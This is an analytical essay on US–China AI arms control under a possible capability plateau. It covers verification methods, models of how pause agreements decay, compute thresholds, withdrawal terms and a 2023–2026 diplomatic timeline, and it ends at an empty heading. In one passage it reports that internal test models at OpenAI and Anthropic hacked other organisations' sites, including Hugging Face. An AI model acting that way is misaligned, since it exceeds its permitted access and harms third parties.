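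Not all Chinese participants regard the nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow as a model. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American who had recently met Communist Party advisers in Beijing recalls telling a counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to learn to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this had turned out badly for the Soviets. This is one anecdote, and arms control did not cause the Soviet Union's collapse, but a government that draws this lesson might distrust even a treaty with equal terms.

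Several writers have suggested ways to make a deal before China catches up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) accept that China will not sign anything that makes it second for good. They propose that the United States use the threat of "throttling" to press for a deal that would slow both countries. In the terms of the table above, the threat would work if it made China expect to fall further behind without a deal, instead of catching up. Japan signed in 1922 partly out of such a fear, but its case also shows that an agreement reached this way can breed resentment.

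*Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay in China Books Review, starts from the Soviet precedent and argues that serious talks on controlling AI must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. It also warns that the further behind China feels, the more reason it has for sabotage. Until China catches up, the essay recommends a rule that would apply to whoever is ahead. When a model crosses a defined threshold, others would get time to repair their defences, and Beijing would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook the American ones. This rule does not freeze anyone's rank, so it avoids the objection Zhao describes.

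Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026) that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. Singer rejects both waiting for China to become desperate and holding out for a comprehensive treaty, but also warns that agreeing only on what is possible today could leave the countries with rules that technology overtakes. A plateau would reduce that danger until progress resumed.

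### What level rivals would still compete over

If a plateau brought the best American and Chinese models level, each government would have less reason to refuse a limit on models, but the two countries would still have unequal computing power. Anthropic cites a comparison of company plans in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A treaty that limited only models would leave that gap in place, much as SALT I did not limit warheads, in which the United States led. Overhang would also favour whoever had more compute when the plateau ended.

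Beijing would want a treaty to count chips, and Washington would be reluctant to trade away its main advantage, its lead in chips. China's strengths, including cheap energy, abundant data and talented engineers, are hard to put in a treaty. The two sides could accept equality in principle and disagree about what to measure, as British and American admirals did in 1927. They would also keep competing over customers and military uses, as Sullivan and Feldman expect in their scenarios where AI progress is bounded.

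Another difficulty is that the plateau would have to last long enough for China to catch up and for the two sides to negotiate. Starting eight months behind, China would need 8 to 16 months to draw level, depending on its pace. If serious talks began only then and took as long as SALT I, the plateau would have to last between three and four years. If they took the four years Guest expects, it would have to last about five. Starting talks earlier would save time, but China would be negotiating while it still expected to catch up.

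## Whether restraint can be verified during a plateau

Rivals who had reached equal capabilities and agreed to stop would still have to check on each other. Inspectors who see enough to be sure that a country is keeping its promise may also learn how to defeat that country. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states arm freely when agreed limits would leave them all better off. A plateau would probably reduce how much inspectors need to see, but it might increase how much useful information inspections reveal to a rival.

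### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which could build a weapon while the other watches. For an agreement to hold, the watching state must be likely enough to detect a secret programme that the other has no incentive to start one. But what the watching state learns from inspections must not help it so much that it would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the agreement. Agreements fail when no level of inspection meets both conditions. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was, because they could make the inspections as thorough as necessary.

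Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have required because it feared they would expose its weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The battleship limits of 1922 did not need such inspections, since spies could track battleships without permission.

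A plateau should make cheating easier to deter, because a secret programme would be less likely to succeed. To illustrate this with invented numbers in Coe and Vaynman's model, suppose a successful breakout is worth 6 to a country, which spends 0.2 on each attempt and loses benefits worth 4 if its rival discovers the cheating. In the model a success becomes known at once, so inspectors matter only for attempts that have not yet succeeded. To deter cheating, they must catch all of these attempts if the chance of success is 70% and 40% of them if it is 50%, but they need not catch any if it is 10%.

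How much an inspection exposes depends on the weapon and the country. Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products need closer inspection. Inspection also exposes more when the site holds other secrets or the government is secretive. Most of these problems apply to AI. A model is a file, and the data centre that runs it may also hold customers' data, a company's research methods and military work. METR's assessors met a version of the conflict between inspection and secrecy even inside one American company, when Anthropic redacted much of their best evidence.

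### A technology with many uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and found that two properties explain much of how hard each one is to limit. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines what else inspectors would see.

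| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the 1970s; several agreements, with many ways to check them | Warships and aircraft; limits that states check from outside, or by restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Production of nuclear fuel; agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since the 1970s; almost no agreements |

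Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, made up of technologies whose military and civilian versions look alike and which are built into much else. Of the five technologies they place there, only modern biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Inspectors would have to study AI systems from the inside to tell military from civilian ones, and governments will refuse to allow that because the same systems will be part of so much else. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage.

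Technologies can move between these categories as they mature. In the 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and long-range missiles with the same boosters from similar sites. American negotiators wanted inspections of both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the United States could tell them apart from outside and dropped its demand for inspections. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. Early ones had few uses and clear purposes, but later spacecraft could repair a satellite or sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

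A plateau could make restraint easier or harder to verify. A race to adopt AI would spread it through more offices, factories and armies, so inspectors would see more things their hosts wanted to hide. But if chip designers turned to cheap processors that can run AI systems but are impractical for training them, the equipment for developing AI would start to look different from the equipment for using it, as missiles came to look different from space rockets. Widespread adoption seems almost certain in a long plateau, while a shift to separate chips would depend on market demand or on governments asking for it.

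### How an agreement runs down

Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for somebody to respond. The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much time they would have in a pause that two countries had chosen. In the main example the follower is six months behind. The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress follows this rule:

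speed of progress = research productivity × (compute used for research)^0.5

Research productivity rises tenfold over the period, because better AI helps with the research. With this exponent, four times the compute only doubles the speed. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, so the speed a country could reach at a given level of capability doubles every year.

The follower does its own research, much more slowly, and closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. This learning accounts for 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it draws closer, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow China, which would have weaker models to distil and weaker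 algorithms to steal. At Gan's ratio of two to one, an eight-month gap would take about 16 months to close. Nobody has measured the 81%, which comes from fitting the model to assumed gaps.

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but data centres keep growing. The later a secret programme starts, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to catch up. The leader's window to respond is that catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own development.

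Gan then considers how much monitoring would be worthwhile to the two countries. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but only 1 if it is caught in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught within the response window reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach 32%, and neither country will give up more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing.

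| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost (racing is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. Other assumptions move that date considerably.

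| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never worthwhile |

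In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Even then, halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, at least at the start. Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so worth more to both sides.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction in which the dates shift matters more than the dates themselves. The model probably makes agreement look too easy in two ways. First, it treats a 32% chance of detection as enough because that removes the profit from cheating, but 68% of secret advances would still succeed. At Gan's prices, a government that insisted on catching at least half of them would find monitoring too expensive from the first day. Second, the model counts only the resources that monitoring uses,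 which Coe and Vaynman consider negligible, and omits the military secrets that monitoring could expose, which they consider the main obstacle.

Gan's assumption that being overtaken is a defeat in itself makes agreement look too hard. In the model, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats is overtaken for a time but still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. If only the final level matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

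The results also depend on how dangerous a race would be. If the game uses the underlying scenario's risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe from full-speed development, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to resume it. At a 25% chance, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because each side gains too little from it to justify monitoring. A plateau that made AI look safer could have the same effect, even if cheating became harder.

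### How the cause of the plateau changes the clock

Gan models only a chosen pause, so what follows about plateaus is inferred from the paper's equations. If nobody chose the plateau, the follower could catch up while the leader stalled, and the two might be level by the time they signed an agreement. For level rivals, Gan assumes that a secret advance is decisive once it matches the progress the leader would have made in its first 12 months at full speed. The table shows how long a secret programme would need to get that far, depending on when it starts and what caused the plateau. It assumes that a missing idea cuts research productivity to a tenth, and that a collapse in investment stops compute from growing.

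| Start of the secret programme (months into the plateau) | Chosen pause | Missing idea | Lost investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 41.5 months | 17.3 months |
| 12 | 7.0 months | 31.0 months | 17.3 months |
| 24 | 3.9 months | 21.7 months | 17.3 months |
| 36 | 2.0 months | 14.0 months | 17.3 months |

In a voluntary pause the window shrinks quickly, and evenly matched rivals would no longer find the agreement worthwhile after month 12.4. If progress has stalled for lack of a new idea, that date comes 40 months later, because compute growth needs that long to make up for a tenfold loss in productivity. If investment has collapsed, the window doesn't shrink until money returns. A chip shortage would have much the same effect.

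On these figures, a plateau caused by a missing idea is the easiest to monitor for the first two years, but only as long as the idea stays missing. Once somebody finds it, research productivity recovers and the window drops to the value in the "chosen pause" column. In month 24 it would fall from 21.7 months to 3.9. The finder's rival would not know this had happened. Unless inspectors could detect the discovery, a cautious government would therefore have to pay for enough monitoring to cover the shorter window all along, at nearly twice the price that Gan's countries are willing to pay.

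If investment fell, a discovery would be easier to contain, because nobody would have new data centres to exploit it in. Existing chips would remain, though, and a government could take over idle ones at little cost. The parties to an agreement reached during a financial slump would need to list the locations of those chips before somebody bought them up.

### Overhang and ageing thresholds

Overhang shrinks these windows and also uses up some of the time that a plateau gives diplomacy. If compute doubled every six months throughout a three-year plateau, it would grow 64-fold. By Gan's rule, research could then proceed eight times as fast, and a year's progress would take less than two months. The real speedup would probably be smaller, because companies would build less if better models stopped arriving, and most of the new chips would be serving customers, who would notice if someone took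 them away.

A treaty could limit the number of chips as well as how they are used. If compute stopped growing, the opportunity to do this would remain. But governments would probably resist a cap on chips more strongly than a ban on large training runs, because a cap would restrict the spread of existing AI, which is what they would be competing over during a plateau.

Limits on training weaken for a different reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Several openly available models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. The draft would also allow no more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost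 about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the cluster that inspectors had to watch for would shrink at the same rate, from 10,000 chips to about 370 in three years. The 16 unmonitored chips would then need under four weeks to reproduce a model that had once required 10^24 operations. For this reason the draft restricts both the size of training runs and research into better algorithms.

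Recent evidence suggests that algorithms matter even more than such plans assumed. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, while compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for research. The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was bad news for most proposed agreements. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would publish algorithmic discoveries on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another forum member replied that Kaplan's figure of 10^26 operations covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so the strongest could have used more.

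Small clusters may also gain less from new algorithms than the average trend implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A threefold yearly gain at the frontier would then overstate a hidden cluster's gain, and thresholds would become outdated more slowly.

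A plateau caused by a general shortage of ideas would slow the ageing further. If developers still found cheaper ways to match the best systems, negotiators would need to track both the frontier and the cost of matching it.

### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, whereas developers can spread one training run over many modest sites. Inspectors would have to monitor sites with about 5,000 chips, and perhaps smaller ones. Verification methods differ in how much information they reveal and how soon they could be ready.

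| Method | What it could establish | What the host has to expose | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How many chips a site holds, and that none leave | The inside of the data centre | Immediate |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is, from how fast it answers distant servers | Little else | One to three years for an added processor, two to five for new chips |
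| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That a group cannot join a large training run | Physical access, but no code | Needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running samples of declared work | That a site's records are honest | Code and data, unless both sides trust the place that re-runs them | Needs a trusted data centre, which would take years |
| Processors that watch a chip's memory | What kind of work the chip is doing | Little, if the processor resists tampering | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to fit it |
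| Testing a model in a sealed environment | That the tested model is the one in use | Little, if the chips are secure | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not safe against states |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know | Whatever staff choose to reveal | Among the soonest |

Several of these methods try to avoid Coe and Vaynman's conflict by revealing one fact and hiding the rest. One limits the connections between groups of chips, so an inspector needs to check only the cables. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to the outside can run a model that answers customers' questions, which takes little data transfer, but cannot exchange the much larger volumes that joint training with other groups requires.

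Two years after those estimates, the tools that keep the most information hidden are still unfinished. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes only a small group of engineers working on them. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. The engineering is therefore more urgent before a plateau than during one, when few governments would switch off AI that their economies use just to prevent an advance that nobody expects.

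Engineers disagree about which verification system to build first. One would check that chips only run approved models, which would support a complete halt in training, and the other would check that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder. Plan A would start with the simpler system. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting nearly all the effort there, since verified training would allow some development to continue. A plateau strengthens that warning, because companies that could no longer sell better models would want to train cheaper and more specialised ones and would resist a ban on all training.

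An agreement that allows some training has to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, acknowledge that the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let dangerous work through, and they note that the simplest rule would restrict everything an AI company does. Their proposal exempts some safety research and product development.

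*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that, for slowdowns within one country, companies report how they divide their compute and outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly any limit short of switching off the chips needs such audits, because a company could otherwise evade it by using unmonitored compute. Anthropic has offered something similar, along with a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk staff.

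In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) think that basic audits would fail against companies determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities. If it used that error to hide 6% of its compute during a supposed halt, it would still have an eleventh of its former research compute. By Gan's rule, that would sustain about 30% of its former speed. So even a small auditing error could matter a great deal, and hostile governments would be harder to audit than companies under one country's law.

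Chip accounts are also poorly suited to a plateau caused by a missing idea, because the experiments that found the idea might use too little computing power to reach any threshold. Until whoever found it began using it on a large scale, only interviews, whistleblowers and spies could reveal it.

### Terms for leaving

An agreement signed during a plateau should say what happens when progress resumes. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examined eight weapons and environmental agreements, or pairs of related ones, and found that none set conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most set a time limit or let parties withdraw. The 1991 START treaty ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension, and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice after "extraordinary events". The Washington Naval Treaty let parties withdraw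 on two years' notice without giving a reason.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a country could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long, so the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

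Leaving the conditions until later helps during a plateau because nobody knows what kind of system will end it. The fixed term is riskier. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected no renewal would use the last months to prepare, and a large overhang would give them more to prepare with. A period without serious accidents would also be a poor reason to relax the limits because, as Finke notes, it is weak evidence about systems the agreement has kept anyone from building.

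Five years is also far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart. During a plateau that nobody chose, the parties could instead tie stricter inspections to agreed signs that progress was resuming, such as a jump in test scores or a sudden fall in pretraining loss. Those signs would not reveal a secret discovery, so some inspection would have to continue throughout the plateau.

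The notice period raises a similar difficulty. In the table for level rivals, a country that resumed development in month 36 would need only two months to gain a decisive lead. Four months' notice would give the others time to prepare, if the departing country kept to the limits until the notice ran out. A two-year notice like that of 1922 would give more warning, but it would also hold a country to the limits when an outsider had just overtaken it.

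The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides another way to leave an agreement. A party can sometimes withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically alters its obligations. When a plateau ended, a government might argue that it had accepted limits only because AI had stalled. The rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, however, so negotiators could weaken this argument by stating in the treaty that they expect progress to resume and intend the limits to apply when it does.

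## AI diplomacy and the perceived pace of progress, 2023 to 2026

Since governments began negotiating over AI, many observers have twice thought that progress had stalled, though it had not. In late 2024 journalists reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and in August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected far more. Because governments act on what they believe about AI, these two perceived plateaus offer a rough test of how a real one would affect diplomacy. If a plateau makes officials complacent, diplomacy should have slowed both times and sped up in 2026, when progress was clearly fast.

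| Date | Signs of fast or slow progress | Diplomatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Fast: GPT-4 had appeared in March | Bletchley summit; Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Mixed: several models match GPT-4, none far exceeds it | US–China talks in Geneva, without result; Seoul summit |
| November 2024 | **Perceived plateau:** reports of weakening returns to scale | Biden and Xi agree that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons |
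| January–February 2025 | Fast: OpenAI has just announced o3, and DeepSeek releases R1 | Paris summit; the US and Britain decline to sign the declaration |
| August 2025 | **Perceived plateau:** GPT-5 disappoints | UN sets up a scientific panel on AI |
| October 2025 | Talk of a slowdown continues | Trump and Xi agree in Busan to "work together" on AI |
| April–May 2026 | Fast: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Beijing summit; agreement to hold talks on AI |
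| July 2026 | Fast: AI companies' own models hack outside sites; "Pacing the Frontier" letter | China launches an AI cooperation organisation |
| September 2026 | Fast: GPT-6 Astra | First AI talks under Trump; regular dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | Fast: Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Shenzhen meeting; understanding on military AI |

The dates partly support the complacency view, since diplomacy was busiest in the year of fastest progress. But one of the clearest promises in the table came during a perceived plateau, and the Paris summit went badly three weeks after a striking advance.

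### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Both steps followed a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had startled officials, though neither placed limits on AI development.

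The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Economist reports that the United States sent senior security officials and technical experts, while China sent political officials, who would not discuss safety unless the United States lifted its chip export controls. American diplomats also complained that China used dialogue as a bargaining tool. China had broken off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Alarm about AI had brought the two sides to the talks, but they wanted to discuss different things.

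### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had advocated ever larger training runs, told Reuters that the gains from this approach had levelled off.

The Biden administration carried on as before. Two weeks before the reports, its national security adviser had launched a memorandum directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make more use of frontier models (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). A week after the reports, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Government AI safety institutes from ten members of a new international network, which did not include China, then met in San Francisco.

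The administration also kept competing. It tightened chip controls in December and again in January, and on 14 January 2025 Biden signed an order to speed up data centre construction. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) recalled the vision of AI in the public interest that she had set out at the first safety summit, and called American leadership "imperative" for achieving it. Days before leaving office, Sullivan warned in an interview that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe.

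This episode is weak evidence about complacency because it was so short. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, about six weeks after the first reports of a slowdown. Trump had also just won the presidential election, so Biden's officials had two months to finish their work, whatever they thought of the news. The nuclear promise does show that leaders can still agree to something already prepared during a perceived plateau.

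### Paris, 2025

The Paris summit suggests that fast AI progress does not produce safety diplomacy by itself. Three weeks before the summit, on the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's best. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance moved the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as a White House official later put it (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). China signed the final declaration, but the United States declined to.

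The change of government explains the American refusal to sign better than the pace of AI does. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that Biden's officials thought the United States could lead an AI race with no visible finish, so it made sense to manage shared dangers along the way. Trump's officials, in his account, thought the race could be won, which made most of those dangers secondary. R1 probably strengthened that attitude, because the surprise came from a Chinese company. But Britain, whose government had not changed since the previous July, also declined to sign, complaining that the text was too vague about governance and national security.

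### GPT-5 and the mood in Washington

Axios (2025) wrote that GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, landed "with a thud" despite good test results and praise from early users. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, it performed about as well as existing OpenAI models on many coding tests and well below a competitor on ARC-AGI-2. But it also set a record for the length of task an AI can handle, completing half of the software tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes.

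Trump's advisers responded within days. David Sacks, who then led White House policy on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (his post is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025)). If they were right, he argued, a self-improving leader should have left everyone else behind. He said that instead the top models clustered at similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising. Sacks called this "Goldilocks" because five American companies were competing and none dominated, though he added that this could change (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong", according to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*.

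Sacks's evidence concerned the gap between five companies, which can stay small while all of them improve quickly. He acknowledged strong improvement in the same post, but many people in Washington still got the message that AI had stalled. Zvi quotes a policy specialist who was getting questions about the "failure" of GPT-5 from people who hardly used AI. Zvi suspects that advocates of selling American AI worldwide encouraged the idea that AI had stalled because it suited them.

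There is much less evidence that disappointment with GPT-5 changed any decision. The White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", on 23 July, two weeks before the launch. The administration had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but it agreed in July, also before the launch, to let them resume. In August it allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue. The perceived plateau gave officials a new argument for a policy they had already chosen.

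Existing diplomatic efforts also continued. On 26 August the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue, whose terms diplomats had been negotiating since the previous autumn. Trump and Xi agreed to "work together" on AI when they met in Busan in October, but the meeting was mainly about trade and they didn't define the phrase.

In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei argues that such swings of opinion are a poor guide to the pace of AI because capabilities have risen smoothly throughout. Amodei runs an AI company and has an interest in that conclusion, but the record of 2026 supports it. A government that followed these swings would have relaxed twice in ten months without good reason.

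### From Mythos to Shenzhen

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. According to The Economist, Chinese state media were sceptical at first, then wrote of its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", and a Russian broadcaster called it worse than a nuclear bomb. In early May the White House was considering a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release. Hardin (2026) called Mythos a "wakeup call" in *White House working group on AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme AI risks.

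Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" in areas including biological, nuclear and cyber risks (Salvador, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, 2026). China's foreign ministry then announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

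In July, before those talks began, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' sites. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Both companies paused training, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. They also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published that month on slowing AI development, which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies eventually signed.

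Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the end of the visit, the White House announced the incident channel and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

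The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a general agreement on safety. The next day Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

Comparing the Busan and Beijing meetings helps isolate the effect of rapid progress, because the same two presidents met about seven months apart with a trade dispute running through both meetings. In Busan in October 2025, after the GPT-5 disappointment, they produced a phrase about AI. In Beijing in May 2026, the month after Mythos, they agreed to hold talks, and by September they had a dialogue and a channel. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, also reports that Mythos had heightened concern among senior people in both countries. This is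 only one comparison, and relations between the two governments had changed in other ways by May.

### Other explanations

Trade could explain much of the timetable. Trump had announced at Busan that he would visit Beijing in the spring, so Mythos did not cause the May summit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the results as "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. Asia Times (2026) described a package of Chinese commitments on soybeans, energy and aircraft. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that both countries' trade negotiators now coordinated the AI talks, whereas diplomats and science officials had run the first round, so they expected the talks to lean towards export controls.

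Trade negotiators meet often, which may be why the channel came together quickly. The same arrangement could make AI safety something to trade for soybeans or chips. Unlike in Geneva, China talked in 2026 while the main chip controls remained, although Xi still wanted them loosened. By then the United States had allowed sales of somewhat better chips, and trade negotiators can discuss chips and safety in the same talks, so China may have found a better place to press its old demand. Either way, trade is a better explanation for why the leaders kept meeting than for why they chose a channel for AI incidents.

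The change of government in 2025 helps explain why that year produced so little, but not why 2026 produced more, because Trump was president in both. Trump's officials had changed their minds about some kinds of government control. In June 2026 they used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks, and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes these interventions as a secret licensing system in practice, and suggests they could give Washington more to talk about with Beijing.

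Of the possible explanations for this diplomacy, cyber incidents matter most to the question of a plateau. The July hacks came too late to explain the May agreement to hold talks, but they closely fit the form of the September channel. Before the talks, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Such hacks depend on earlier progress but could continue for years after progress stopped. If governments were responding mainly to accidents, diplomacy could still happen during a plateau that began after dangerous systems existed, but probably not during an earlier one. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, told The Economist that, historically, real momentum has come only after a tragic accident, citing the Bhopal chemical leak and the Chernobyl meltdown.

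Some Chinese commentators claimed that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times (2026)). American estimates of a gap of several months do not support this, though a mistaken fear can still influence a government. Former American officials gave another motive, which does not depend on fear. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued at an Asia Society event in July that talking lets Washington see what China is doing, including where it is vulnerable. By that reasoning, talks would remain useful during a plateau, when each side would be trying to work out whether the other had found a way forward.

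### What the steps commit anyone to

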